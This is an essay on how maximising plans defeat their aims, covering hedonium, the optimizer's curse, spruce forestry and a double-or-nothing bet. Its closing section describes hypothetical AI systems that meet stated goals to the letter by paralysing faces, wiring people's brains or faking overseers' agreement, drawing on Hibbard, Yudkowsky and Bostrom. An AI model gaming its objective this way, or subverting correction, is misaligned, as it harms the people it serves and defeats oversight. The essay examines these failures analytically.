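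The designer also has to decide which resource to use most efficiently. Shulman's hedonium maximises pleasure per unit of energy, but *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) defines hedonium as the arrangement of matter with the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Faster hardware may produce more pleasure per kilogram each second and still waste energy as heat. A designer who chose the wrong definition could produce less happiness than her resources allowed, even if she had measured pleasure perfectly.

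### Whether a stripped-down mind can be happy

The mind that needs the fewest resources may be too simple to feel anything. One critic of hedonium imagines a program with a counter labelled "happiness", fixed at its maximum, that keeps printing that it has ultimate happiness. If English speakers swapped the meanings of "happiness" and "suffering", the same message would mean that the program had ultimate suffering, although nothing inside it had changed. Filling the universe with such programs would create no more happiness than filling it with smiley faces.

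According to the critic, this is because the program's symbols don't refer to anything. Napoleon at Waterloo could make predictions about the battle, and events would confirm or refute them. Suppose a brain forms by chance, far from any battle, and passes through the same states as Napoleon's. Its predictions concern nothing around it, and it will probably disintegrate before it can test any. The critic thinks this brain lacks real understanding, but that a simulated Napoleon in a simulated battle could have it, because his symbols would match the world he deals with.

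Suppose the ecstatic moment includes a memory of an earlier joy. For the critic, the program has to store, retrieve and use memories in a way that would let an outside observer work out what they were, whatever their labels. Labelling an item "memory" is not enough, because a programmer could relabel it "spatula" without changing how the program runs. Expectations are even harder to include. An expectation should sometimes prove right and sometimes prove wrong, but if every copy of a moment has the same future, the expectation in it is either always right or always wrong.

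The critic ends up with minds that explore, choose, learn and interact, and would probably not object to making them as happy as possible. But such minds seem to be agents who happen to be very happy, so "hedonium" no longer seems the right word for them.

A defender of hedonium can accept most of this and answer that it only sets a minimum complexity, which limits how densely a designer can pack happiness. The minimum might be quite low, since an animal could perhaps be as happy as a person. The critic thinks it is higher than the complexity of a human mind, because the design needs both a mind and surroundings rich enough to give it something to think about. Either way, the hedonist can keep her goal and only has to change how she allocates resources. If a bare mind requires 100 units of resources in the invented model instead of 1, the best plan yields 0.05B instead of 0.5B, and each mind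 should have an intensity of 10. The critic's argument would therefore weaken the case for mild contentment, because each additional mind would require more resources.

Pleasure also may not have to be about anything. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), a paper on whether AI systems could have well-being, distinguishes sensory pleasure, such as the pleasure of a warm bath, from propositional pleasure, such as being pleased that a shop is open. A program would need some grasp of shops to be pleased that one was open, but the pleasure of a warm bath isn't about anything.

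Sensory pleasure may be a kind of feeling. *AI Wellbeing* identifies the main alternative as an attitudinal theory, on which a sensation is pleasant because the person who has it is pleased to be having it. On this theory, pleasure requires sensations and the ability to take an attitude towards them, which rules out a system that only counts, but it doesn't obviously require true beliefs about the outside world. If pleasure is simply a distinctive feeling, it might require even less, though calling a painful sensation pleasure wouldn't make it pleasant.

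Another reply is to imagine human brains instead of the program, kept in pleasure by direct stimulation. These brains would seem to contain plenty of real pleasure and very little else. The critic asks whether people who never use their memories really still have them, and whether they would differ from people whose brains lacked the unused parts. Perhaps they wouldn't differ, but that is a reason to doubt that much of a person remains, not to doubt that the person feels good. The critic's argument is convincing against programs that merely contain the right words, but much weaker against anything that reproduces whatever makes a warm bath pleasant.

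### Whether a copy adds anything

Suppose the designer has found a moment of real happiness that takes few resources to produce. Her plan still requires each copy of it to count separately. In *Quantity of experience*, the philosopher Bostrom (2006) asks whether two brains in identical states have two experiences or one. He uses "Duplication" for the view that they have two and "Unification" for the view that they have one.

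If Unification is true, uniform hedonium is strictly self-defeating and close to the worst plan a hedonist could choose. A trillion exact copies of a moment worth 10 units would contain only 10 units of happiness in total, while a thousand different people with 5 units each would have 5,000.

Bostrom argues for Duplication partly on ethical grounds. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain to the world, and torturing a person would be less bad if an exact copy of the resulting brain state already existed somewhere. The problem is worse if the universe is infinite, as Bostrom thinks quite likely. Random processes would then produce every possible human brain state somewhere, whatever anybody did, so under Unification nobody could ever cause a new pain or pleasure.

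He also argues that Unification would undermine ordinary evidence. The radiation left over from the Big Bang has a temperature of about 2.7 kelvin. In an infinite universe some observers will wrongly measure 3.1, but people can trust their reading of 2.7 because far more observers get that result. If identical experiences merged, each distinct experience of reading 2.7 or 3.1 would exist exactly once, so the correct reading would no longer be the more common one.

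In 2008 Bruno, a contributor to an online mailing list, called the argument from an infinite universe "wishful thinking". The complaint has some force, because Unification could be true even if it made ethics impossible. But Bostrom also points out that the view is an odd account of experience. Under Unification, your brain might become conscious at 10:32 tonight because it had entered a state that no other brain had ever been in, and stop being conscious at 10:34 because its new state had already occurred in a brain in a distant galaxy.

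Bostrom found only one philosopher, Arnold Zuboff, who had explicitly defended Unification in print. Zuboff imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, receiving identical signals. A surgeon swaps matching pieces until each brain is made entirely of the other's original matter. If you were one of the brains, you would end up on the other side without having crossed the table at any particular moment. Zuboff concludes that you must have been on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that the case may leave it puzzling who you are, but that there were two streams of experience throughout.

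Duplication also creates a problem for anyone trying to get the most pleasure per joule. Bostrom imagines a computer made of copper wires that runs a conscious program. An engineer splits every wire and other component lengthwise with a thin sheet of insulation. The signals run as before, but there are now two computers, because each half could carry on by itself if the other received different inputs. So there are also two experiences, although neither half could notice any change. Bostrom argues that there can even be a fractional number of experiences if the insulation is imperfect.

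In this idealised case, the designer has doubled the happiness without using more energy. She should keep splitting the wires until they are too thin to work reliably. Some hedonists may see this as clever engineering, and others as a reason to doubt that they know how to count experiences.

*Which Computations Do I Care About?* proposes that two versions of your brain deserve equal moral weight if you couldn't tell from the inside which one you were. This rules out valuing an original above its copy. But it doesn't show that two identical minds matter twice as much as one, because they would also have equal weight if each counted for half.

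A cautious hedonist can avoid most of the risk by giving each mind a slightly different shade of blue to look at, because under Unification experiences count as one only if they are alike in every detail. Suppose she is 90% confident in Duplication, and that varying the minds would reduce total happiness by 1%. Exact copies then have an expected value of about 90% of the maximum, while varied minds have 99%. She should therefore prefer the varied minds, even though each is slightly less happy or needs slightly more resources.

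William MacAskill's Saturation View goes further and holds that a kind of well-being adds less value the more often it has already occurred. This would favour real variety over different shades of blue. Readers of the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought raised several objections. One, whose identical twin has led a very similar life, asked whether this gave him less moral worth than other people. Another pointed out that in an infinite world every kind of experience would already have occurred infinitely often, so nothing anyone did would matter. A third argued that replacing uniform lives with varied ones can make particular people worse off without benefiting anyone. Even if these objections fail, the Saturation View gives a hedonist who simply adds up pleasure no reason to think that uniform hedonium contains less of it, because the view concerns the value of repeated happiness,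 not its quantity.

### Nobody left to change the design

In *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, Pearce (2019) describes how a committed classical utilitarian with a finished design might think she ought to launch self-replicating probes at nearly the speed of light to turn galaxy after galaxy into utilitronium, another name for hedonium. If she converted everything, nobody would be left to discover a better design or notice a mistake about what happiness is. If the designers had relied on a false theory of consciousness, their blocks might feel nothing or even be in pain.

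Waiting for a better design could produce much more happiness. Suppose that the best design available today would yield 1 unit of happiness a year over the next million years, and that a thousand years of research might find one that yields 2. Converting everything now gives 1,000,000 units. Waiting gives 999,000 units if the research fails and 1,998,000 if it succeeds. Even if there is no happiness during the research, waiting gives more expected happiness as long as the chance of success is above about one in a thousand.

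A hedonist who wants to build now could object that civilisation might destroy itself in those thousand years, or that later generations might give up hedonism and never build anything. If the research has an even chance of success, waiting is still better unless the risk of ending up with nothing exceeds about one in three. She may also worry that galaxies are moving out of reach as the universe expands. But her probes could leave at once, claim as many galaxies as possible, and build nothing until the research was finished.

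She could also leave some people behind. In a proposal by Bostrom, which the paper on orthogonality quotes, almost the entire accessible universe becomes hedonium, but people keep a small preserve such as the Milky Way. The preserve would barely reduce the total pleasure, since a hundred billion galaxies would still produce it. Bostrom's purpose is to accommodate human needs, but people in the preserve could also continue to study happiness. Their discoveries would be useful only if the hedonium elsewhere could still receive instructions. Because the universe is expanding, a correction sent too late would never reach the most distant galaxies.

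Hedonium also needs something to keep it running. *Expression, Support, and Perseverance*, an essay on the theory of value, distinguishes the experiences in which value occurs from those that make them possible, and from everything that keeps those conditions stable, including computers. The essay is agnostic about hedonium for this reason. A designer could leave maintenance to machines that feel nothing, but a machine that repairs each block according to the original plan will also preserve any mistake in the plan.

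Pearce contrasts utilitronium with "gradients of intelligent bliss", in which people would keep most of their values, memories and preferences but have a much higher normal level of happiness. Their moods would still rise and fall with events. He thinks this appeals to people more than utilitronium because they expect to survive it as themselves, whereas a person turned into undifferentiated bliss would seem to be gone.

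Gradients also have an advantage by the hedonist's own criterion. Unlike the town's residents on the drug, people whose happiness moved between 7 and 9 would still feel a little worse when a pump broke, and could still be curious whether something better than 9 was possible. If they averaged 8, they would give up a fifth of the happiness promised by uniform bliss at 10. That would be worth it if uniform bliss had more than a one-in-five chance of yielding nothing.

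Pearce says that, for the foreseeable future, even strict classical utilitarians must work for gradients of pleasure that respond to information, rather than raw, undifferentiated pleasure. But he also thinks their theory may ultimately require them to convert the world into utilitronium once the technology is mature. If the designers had very good reason to believe that their theory of happiness was correct and their design could not be improved, they would have little left to learn from dips in mood when something went wrong. A hedonist would then have no hedonistic reason to keep those dips.

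## Plans chosen on a mistaken picture of the world

A hedonist who plans to convert whole galaxies relies on guesses about consciousness that nobody can yet check. People with much humbler plans also rely on estimates, and they can choose a plan that is worse by their own criterion than one they rejected. Their estimates may contain random errors, or they may overlook something that the plan uses up. Either mistake can happen even when the goal includes everything they value.

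### Why the winning plan disappoints

Suppose the town planner's estimates are unbiased, so that if she estimated the same plan many times, she would be right on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that if she chooses the plan with the highest estimate, she should still expect it to turn out worse than she estimated. A plan can rank highest because it is good or because she has overestimated it, and usually both are true.

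In the proof, E is her estimate of a plan and V is the plan's true value. The plan with the highest true value is b, and the plan she chooses is c.

1. She chose c because it had the highest estimate, so E(c) is always at least as high as E(b).
2. Her estimates are unbiased, so on average E(b) equals V(b). The average of E(c) is therefore at least V(b).
3. No plan is really better than b, so V(b) is at least as high as V(c).

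On average, then, the chosen plan delivers no more than she expects, and it delivers less if her errors can ever push another plan above b. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) reaches the same result with Jensen's inequality, a standard theorem about averages. It relates the result to overfitting, in which a statistical model fits the data used to build it better than it fits new data.

*Optimizer's curse*, an entry on a website about effective altruism, quotes Smith and Winkler's simplest example. Three plans each have a true value of 0, and the errors in their estimated values have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a planner who picks the plan with the highest estimate expects 0.85 on average but gets 0.

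When the plans' true values differ, the planner picks the best plan more often and the disappointment shrinks, though less quickly than Smith and Winkler first reported. If the true values are 1 apart, the planner picks the best plan 73% of the time, but the average disappointment is still 0.54. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected this figure from 0.22 after a reader pointed out an error in their simulation. The average disappointment falls to 0.07 when the true values are 3 apart.

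Bidders at an auction face a similar problem, known as the winner's curse, because the person who most overestimates the prize tends to win it. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) treats the two curses as one mechanism and cites figures from a review. In classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, the winning bid averaged $10.01. Groups of six or seven bidders lost money, while groups of three or four made a profit. In a 1969 sale of oil leases in Alaska, the winning bids totalled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. The classroom auctions are better evidence of overpayment because the experimenters knew what the jar was worth. The gap in Alaska shows that bidders disagreed, but the second-highest bidders may have been too cautious.

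### A hundred untried plans

A planner whose plan turns out worse than she expected may still have chosen well. If she compared similar plans and her estimates were equally reliable, the plan with the highest estimate was her best bet. She defeats her own purpose when an inflated estimate leads her to give up a better option whose value she knew more accurately.

Suppose the town already has a plan that she knows is worth 5, and she is considering a hundred untried plans to replace it. The true values of the untried plans and her errors both follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution with a mean of 0. The standard deviation is 1 for the true values and 3 for the errors. The errors are independent of one another and of the true values.

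The variance of her estimates is 1² + 3² = 10, so their standard deviation is √10, or about 3.16. The highest of a hundred draws from a normal distribution averages about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so her highest estimate averages 2.51 × 3.16, or about 7.9. Only a tenth of the variance comes from real differences between the plans, so the expected true value of the plan with that estimate is a tenth of 7.9, or about 0.8.

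A naive maximiser drops the familiar plan, worth 5, for an untried plan with an estimate of 7.9. With these numbers, at least one of the hundred untried plans will have an estimate above 5 about 99.7% of the time, so she will almost always make this mistake. The chance that any of them is really worth more than 5 is about one in 35,000.

She can't fix this by considering more plans:

| Untried plans | Average of the highest estimate | Average true value of that plan |
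|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 10.3 | 1.0 |

A planner who searches longer finds slightly better plans, but she overestimates their value much more. If she compared the familiar plan with ten untried ones, she would often keep it, but with a thousand she would almost always abandon it, even though it is the best.

### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods, which they call "disciplined skepticism". The planner begins with what plans of this sort are usually worth, then moves towards her estimate only as far as its reliability justifies. For normal distributions, the corrected value is

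m + k(E − m), where k = s² / (s² + e²).

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of such plans' true values, and e is the standard deviation of her errors. In the example, m is 0 and k is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. The correction reduces 7.9 to 0.79, so she keeps the familiar plan. She would switch only if an untried plan had an estimate above 50.

Shrinking can also change how the untried plans rank if she knows more about some than others. An estimate of 6 whose error has a standard deviation of 3 shrinks to 0.6. An estimate of 2 whose error has a standard deviation of 1 shrinks only to 1.0, because k is one half, so the second plan is the better choice. *Decision System Engineering* describes the same effect in selecting people, where a fixed cutoff on raw scores lets in too many members of the group whose scores are noisier.

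To use the formula, the planner must know how much the true values vary and how large her errors are. Her estimates give her only the combined variance, which is about 10. That might be 1 from real differences and 9 from error, or 9 from real differences and 1 from error. In the second case, k is 0.9, the best estimate shrinks only to 7.1, and she should abandon the familiar plan after all.

She could find out more by checking how earlier plans turned out, or by getting a second, independent estimate of every plan. The correlation between the two sets of estimates will be about k, so they will agree closely if most of the variation is real. But if both rest on the same mistaken theory of happiness, they will agree because they share its errors, and she will trust them too much.

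Researchers who run many online experiments have the same difficulty, because they often use one experiment both to choose a change to a website and to measure its effect. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) warn in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that Bayesian corrections are sensitive to the analyst's prior assumptions, arguably more so when she looks only at winners. They propose a separate shrinkage factor for each experiment to reduce this sensitivity. *Valuing Winners* (2026) adds that the best correction depends on the decision-maker's objective. For example, an error in k that does not change which plan comes first is tolerable if the planner only has to choose a plan, but not if she has to promise the council a result.

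### Using up what a plan depends on

Shrinking the forecast would not have saved the town from the drugged water. The planner's forecast of 270,000 units of pleasure was too high because she assumed people would keep mending the pumps, but the drug stopped them from doing so.

A simple model shows how a plan can use up what it depends on. Suppose a woman's happiness in a year equals the amount she spends on pleasure multiplied by her stock of friendship. She has 10 units of time and money to spend each year, and her stock of friendship starts at 1. If she spends all 10 on pleasure, the stock halves every year. If she spends 4 on her friends, the stock stays at 1 and she has 6 left for pleasure.

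| Year | Happiness, spending 10 on pleasure | Total so far | Happiness, spending 6 on pleasure | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 15 | 6 | 12 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 17.5 | 6 | 18 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 18.75 | 6 | 24 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 19.98 | 6 | 60 |

A naive maximiser who treats the stock as fixed expects 100 units over ten years from spending everything on pleasure, but gets about 20. A one-year trial would mislead her by showing 10 units against 6, as she predicted, and repeating it with a thousand people would only make her more confident. To discover the mistake, she would have to run the trial for longer or ask what her friendships depend on.

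Whether she defeats her own purpose depends on how far ahead she looks. If she has only two years to live, spending everything on pleasure gives her 15 units of happiness, and looking after her friends gives her 12. If she looks ahead indefinitely but cares less about later happiness, so that each year counts d times as much as the year before, spending everything gives a total of 10/(1 − d/2) and looking after her friends gives 6/(1 − d). Looking after her friends is better if d is above 4/7, so neglecting them makes sense only if she cares little more than half as much about next year as about this year, or less.

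A sophisticated maximiser with ten years left would do better than either plan in the table by looking after her friends for nine years and spending everything on herself in the last, for a total of 64 units. This is the right choice by her criterion, but someone who cared about her friends for their own sake would not make it. If her friends foresaw the plan, they might leave her before she stopped looking after them.

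Organisations can also depend on things their plans leave out. James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998), a book about failed government schemes, describes two East German factories that struggled to meet their production quotas. Two employees in modest posts kept each factory going. One improvised repairs to old machines, and the other drove around the country bartering soap, wine and other goods for spare parts. Neither role was in the official plan. A manager who cared only about output might have dismissed both employees as unnecessary, and so produced less. Scott argues that planned systems generally rely on informal processes that they can't create or maintain themselves, and he thinks markets rely on trust and cooperation in the same way.

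### German spruce forests

Scott's main example of a system that used up what it depended on is the scientific forestry that developed in Prussia and Saxony in the late eighteenth century. Officials worried about a shortage of wood and wanted a large, steady supply of timber and revenue. Foresters learned to calculate how much wood a forest contained, then began to make the calculation easier by clearing the undergrowth and planting trees of one species and one age in straight rows. They came to favour Norway spruce, which is hardy, grows fast and produces valuable wood.

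The first crop, which could take eighty years to mature, was so profitable that foresters in many other countries copied the method. The next crop often grew less well. Scott quotes Richard Plochmann, who wrote in 1968 that pure spruce stands commonly dropped one or two quality grades within two or three generations. He estimated that production fell by 20 to 30 per cent.

The first spruces grew where broadleaved trees had stood. Their roots followed deep channels left by the old roots, and they fed on the mild humus those trees had produced. By the second generation, the soil was more compact and the roots stayed shallow. Spruce needles also rot slowly and form an acidic humus, which caused nutrients to wash out of the soil. Scott concludes that the first crop did so well largely by living off soil that the old forest had built up.

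Peasants lost grazing, food and medicines when spruce replaced the old woods, and those losses may be the best reason to regret the change. But a forester who wanted only wood could ignore them. He would have reason to regret the spruce only if another forest would have produced more wood, and Plochmann's figure doesn't show whether one would have, because it compares later spruce with earlier spruce. Suppose the first spruce crop yielded 100 units of wood and the next two yielded 75 each, for a total of 250. Planting spruce would then have defeated the forester's purpose only if a mixed forest could have averaged more than about 83 units per crop.

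Spruce compares even less well once storms and insects are considered. Scott points out that a gale or a beetle that destroys trees of one species and age will spare many of the trees in a mixed forest. Foresters also had to spend more to maintain the simplified forest. They put up nesting boxes for birds that had lived in hollow trees, and had schoolchildren tend colonies of ants. But a ruler who needed money for a war might not have cared about the second crop. Scott notes that states in a crisis often took as much as they could from their forests.

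Some of the soil under the spruces may already have been poor when they were planted. Europeans had used their woods intensively for farming as well as timber for centuries, and foresters often managed to enforce the new methods only after industrialisation began (Grewe, 2011, *Woodlands*). Timber and fuelwood cutting, grazing, and raking up fallen leaves had been removing nutrients from European forests for centuries (Prietzel and colleagues, 2020).

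Foresters also disagreed among themselves. Scott mentions that some Germans argued for mixed forests, and by the 1880s critics within the profession were warning of disease and exhausted soil. Many of these critics wanted as much wood as their opponents did, but they expected mixed forests to supply more of it in the long run.

Later measurements don't show a general decline. In *Forest stand growth dynamics in Central Europe have accelerated since 1870*, Pretzsch, Biber and colleagues (2014) studied 36 plots of spruce, each of a single species and age. They found that the volume of wood in comparable stands grew 10% faster in 2000 than in 1960. They attribute this mainly to warmer weather and longer growing seasons, though nitrogen from air pollution probably helped too. In parts of Sweden, second-generation spruce has outgrown the first.

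Warmth and nitrogen could have made up for poorer soil, so these results don't refute Plochmann. They also don't test Scott's claim that uniform forests are fragile, because the researchers had excluded plots damaged by storms or bark beetles. More recently, *Forest growth in Europe shows diverging large regional trends* reports that growth remains above historical levels, but that severe droughts increasingly interrupt it.

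The spruce forests are good evidence that a plan can do well for eighty years by drawing on something its designers have not measured. They are weaker evidence of self-defeat in the strict sense, because Scott shows that foresters harvested less than the first crop would have led them to expect, but not that they harvested less than they could have.

### Double or nothing

Better information would have helped the foresters and the planner, but a maximiser who knows all the odds can still choose a plan that seems certain to ruin her. In January 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen put such a case to Sam Bankman-Fried, then running FTX, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)* (2022). Cowen's game has a 51% chance of creating a second Earth somewhere else and a 49% chance of making everything disappear. Cowen asked whether he would play, and whether he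 would keep playing. Bankman-Fried was willing, provided the two Earths could not affect each other, so that a second Earth really would double the value.

Each round multiplies the expected value by 0.51 × 2, or 1.02. After ten rounds, the expected value is 1.02¹⁰ (about 1.22) times the original stake. But the player has anything left only if she wins every round, and the chance of that is 0.51¹⁰, or about 0.12%. If she does, she has 1,024 Earths. After fifty rounds, the expected value is about 2.7 times the original stake, and the chance that she has anything left is about one in 420 trillion.

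Playing ten rounds serves the aim of maximising expected value, because ten rounds have a higher expected value than stopping earlier. The player will almost certainly end up with less than if she had refused to play, but she knew that when she began and judged that a chance of 1,024 Earths was worth the risk. Playing ten rounds is a terrible plan if her aim is to be likely to end up with a great deal.

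But someone who always accepts another round will eventually lose everything, with probability 1, even though each bet raises her expected value when she takes it. She would have done better to refuse the first bet, in both actual and expected value. The proof that no plan can beat a true maximum doesn't apply here, because there is no maximum. Stopping after eleven rounds has a higher expected value than stopping after ten, and so on without end.

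Philosophers disagree about whether anyone should accept even a limited number of such bets. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* considers a choice between a guaranteed modest amount of value and a tiny chance of an arbitrarily large amount. Wilkinson argues that refusing the tiny chance leads to worse problems than preferring it, even though preferring it seems fanatical.

One of these problems arises from trade-offs that look attractive one at a time. Suppose a woman who is certain of a prize can make it ten times as large by giving up 1% of her chance of getting it. The trade seems well worth making, and so does repeating it. After a thousand trades, her chance is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* describes three responses to such cases. She can be reckless and accept the final gamble. She can be timid and turn down some trade,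 however large the gain and however small the added risk. Or she can accept that each trade is an improvement but deny that the final gamble must therefore be better than the certain prize.

Timidity has odd consequences. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Wilkinson's paper, people who reject fanaticism but want to treat large and small stakes alike must sometimes choose a minuscule benefit over a vast one that is very slightly less probable. For those who instead hold that extra value counts for less the more there is already, the worth of saving someone today could depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt, since their lives are part of the total. Wilkinson finds this much harder to accept than fanaticism.

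Diminishing value would make Cowen's game unattractive. If two Earths were only √2 times as good as one, each round would multiply the expected value by 0.51 × 1.41, or about 0.72, and nobody should play. Most people value money this way, because a second million is less useful than the first. A utilitarian would find it harder to value happy people this way, because the second billion enjoy their lives as much as the first.

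*Flipping Out*, an essay on a similar game, argues that our intuitions about such cases are terrible and that the paradox disappears once we fully accept that the prize is that good. A reader commenting on another copy of the essay, *Would you destroy a better world to save this one?*, objected that a better prize can easily make the game worth playing, but that Bankman-Fried had accepted strict double or nothing. The objection seems right. A good enough prize can justify a single risky bet without justifying a policy of risking everything again after each win.

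In real life, nobody would know that the chance of winning was exactly 51%. If it were 49%, ten rounds would have an expected value of 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82, times the stake. Someone who had searched many gambles for favourable odds would be especially likely to make an error of this size, because of the optimiser's curse. The risk of such an error is a good reason to turn down real bets like Cowen's, but he stipulated the odds. A player who accepts them and cares only about expected value has to stop at some point to keep anything, even though playing another round always has a higher expected value than stopping.

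## When a goal is met to the letter

Better estimates would have helped the town planner, and a stopping rule would have helped the player in Cowen's game, but neither helps a person who has stated the wrong goal. A machine pursuing that goal could predict every result correctly and reach the highest possible score, and she might still wish she had never switched it on. Writers on artificial intelligence have worked out many examples, and the best known are about smiling.

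### Hibbard's machines and the molecular smile

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) asked how people could live safely with machines far more intelligent than themselves. He distrusted fixed laws like Isaac Asimov's for fictional robots, because laws are ambiguous and a very intelligent machine might look for loopholes. He wanted to give machines emotions instead, above all unconditional love for all humans. Engineers would first build simple machines that learned to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build what these machines had learned into more intelligent machines as basic values, so that human happiness reinforced whatever behaviour had led to it.

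Hibbard himself warned against reducing a machine's values to a single number such as average happiness, because the machine might then cause the deaths of unhappy people. If three people have happiness levels of 9, 9 and 3, the average is 7, and it rises to 9 if the third person dies. His model for the machine's values was a mother who values each of her children and gives most attention to the one who needs it.

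Yudkowsky raised a different worry in a book chapter circulated in draft in 2006. Suppose engineers train a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to tell smiling faces from frowning ones. He asked whether an enormously powerful machine would cover the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces if it valued whatever this network classified as a smile.

The faces would be tiny because a machine with a fixed amount of material can make the most smiles by using the smallest object that still counts as one. A human body contains roughly 7 × 10²⁷ atoms. If a molecular smiley needed a thousand atoms, the material in one smiling person would make about 7 × 10²⁴ of them.

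In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) objected that Yudkowsky was assuming a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley from a human face, a difference even simple networks could learn. Yudkowsky (2006) replied by email that the machine is the code, so there is no separate machine to look the code over and hand it back if it does the wrong thing. The mistake looks stupid only to someone who already knows what the programmers wanted.

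Yudkowsky developed this answer in *Magical Categories*. Suppose three photographs of smiles are labelled positive, while frowns, cats, a boat and a car are labelled negative. A rule that accepts only human smiles fits every label, but so does a rule that also accepts molecular smileys. The examples can't show which rule the programmers meant, because none of them is a molecular smiley. There are also too many possible images to label them all. A black-and-white picture 256 pixels on each side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ such pictures, and vastly more ways of dividing them into smiles and everything else.

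Hibbard was surely right that engineers could train a network to reject molecular smileys. But they would have to think of every other strange case too, or trust the network to extend the concept as they would. Yudkowsky also had a better argument, which holds even if the machine recognises human smiles perfectly. While the machine was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing people, so it would appear to work well. Once it was powerful enough, it could wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start making copies of them.

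This argument works against a machine that values smiles, but Hibbard had proposed machines that value happiness and learn to recognise it partly from smiles. In 2004, he added that people's agreement should keep correcting the machine's idea of happiness. Yudkowsky replied that the machine could then mass-produce things resembling programmers who agreed. They disagreed partly about whether training would give a machine the concept of happiness or only a concept of its outward signs, and neither had a machine to test this on.

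### From smiling to happiness

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) considers designers who are programming a superintelligence, a machine that vastly outperforms humans at nearly every intellectual task. The designers notice the problem and try to reword the goal.

The machine's first goal is to "make us smile", and the people who set it perhaps imagine that it will tell jokes. Instead, it paralyses people's facial muscles into a permanent smile, which is quicker and more reliable than joking. According to a commentary on the book from IEET, a technology think tank, people have built-in filters that stop them from considering such a method, and a machine may have none.

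The designers then ask the machine to make people smile without directly interfering with their facial muscles. This rules out the paralysis, but the machine can stimulate the part of the brain that controls those muscles. If the designers forbid that too, it might turn to drugs or threats. However many methods they forbid, the goal still doesn't require anyone to be happy.

So they replace it with "make us happy", and the machine implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of people's brains. This goal works much better than the previous one, because people really feel good and the machine gains nothing by faking the outward signs. But it doesn't specify what people should be happy about, whether they must agree to the operation, or what else their lives should contain. Bostrom adds that electrodes would be rather inefficient. The machine could copy people's minds into computers, give the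 copies the digital equivalent of a drug, record one minute of ecstasy, and replay it for ever on fast hardware. If the copies counted as "us", this would produce far more pleasure.

The rewording also assumes that the designers have solved the hard problem of defining happiness in code. Programming languages have no basic term for happiness, and Bostrom points out that defining it through other human concepts, such as enjoyment or fulfilment, would not be enough. The definition would ultimately have to be written in terms of mathematical operations and the contents of a computer's memory.

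Whether the electrodes are a failure depends on what the designers meant. In *Friendly superintelligent AI*, Prinzing describes the result as "vacuous, drooling euphoria" and denies that it is a life well lived. Most people who would refuse Nozick's experience machine would agree. A hedonist who meant pleasant feeling from any source would not object on those grounds, although she would want to know whether the replayed minute was conscious and whether each repetition added anything.

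Prinzing's own proposal is close to Hibbard's. He would instruct the machine to love humanity, and let its understanding of love deepen as it became more intelligent. He cites psychological studies in which people found it contradictory to say that someone loves another person but doesn't care about her well-being for her own sake. A loving machine would therefore have a reason to reject electrodes if they were bad for people. Prinzing admits that it would also need sensible views about well-being, since a religious zealot may sincerely believe that forcing people to convert helps them. If the machine were a hedonist, its love for people might lead it to implant the electrodes.

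### Telling the failures apart

Bostrom calls these solutions perverse instantiations, meaning that they meet the letter of a goal but violate what its author meant. The idea is much older than computers. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, mentions genies and King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and found that his food did too. One reader in the group pointed out that genies in stories often twist a wish on purpose, whereas a machine would do exactly what its goal required and harm people as a side effect.

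An unforeseen maximum is a perverse instantiation that occurs because the machine searches a wider range of plans than its designers considered. Among the plans the designers considered, the one with the highest score is also good. The machine finds another plan that scores higher but is much worse. If V is the stated criterion and W is the intended value, the designers expected plan x and got plan y, where V(y) > V(x) but W(y) is far below W(x).

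In a 2009 talk, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested that an AI should maximise improvements in how well it could compress what it observed. He expected this to lead to science and art, which find patterns in a confusing world. Yudkowsky suggested from the audience that the machine would meet this goal better by building devices that encrypted long strings of ones and zeros and then revealed the key. Each string would look random until the key made it almost perfectly compressible.

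In *Edge instantiation*, Yudkowsky describes a still narrower problem, in which the highest-scoring plan is so extreme that the designers would hardly recognise it as an example of what they asked for. He credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the underlying observation that maximising some features of a solution tends to push unconstrained features to extreme values. For example, maximising the number of smiles would shrink each smile, and maximising people's safety would eliminate their freedom.

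The molecular smileys fit all three descriptions, but other versions of the smile case separate them. Suppose a machine stops searching when it finds any plan that makes everyone smile, and that plan happens to be paralysis. This is a perverse instantiation, but paralysis need not be the maximum of anything. Now suppose a machine can only send messages and money, and it gets the most smiles by paying people to smile at cameras. If its designers had thought only of jokes, this would be an unforeseen maximum, though the smiles would look normal.

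Edge instantiation also helps explain why Bostrom's designers have so much trouble rewording the goal. If they forbid the highest-scoring plan, the best remaining plan will probably be extreme too. In Yudkowsky's example, a sorcerer's apprentice tells a machine to fill a cauldron and returns to find the workshop flooded. If he forbids it to move more than 50 kilograms, it can build other machines to carry the water. If he scores it 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise, it can keep refilling the cauldron to raise the probability of success from 99.9% to 99.99%.

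### Whose purpose the machine defeats

A machine that maximises the number of smiles by covering the galaxy with molecular smileys does not defeat its own goal, because no available alternative would have produced more smiles. The plan fails when judged by W, the happiness that the smiles were supposed to indicate. The town planner's drug would have been a similar case if machines had mended the pumps.

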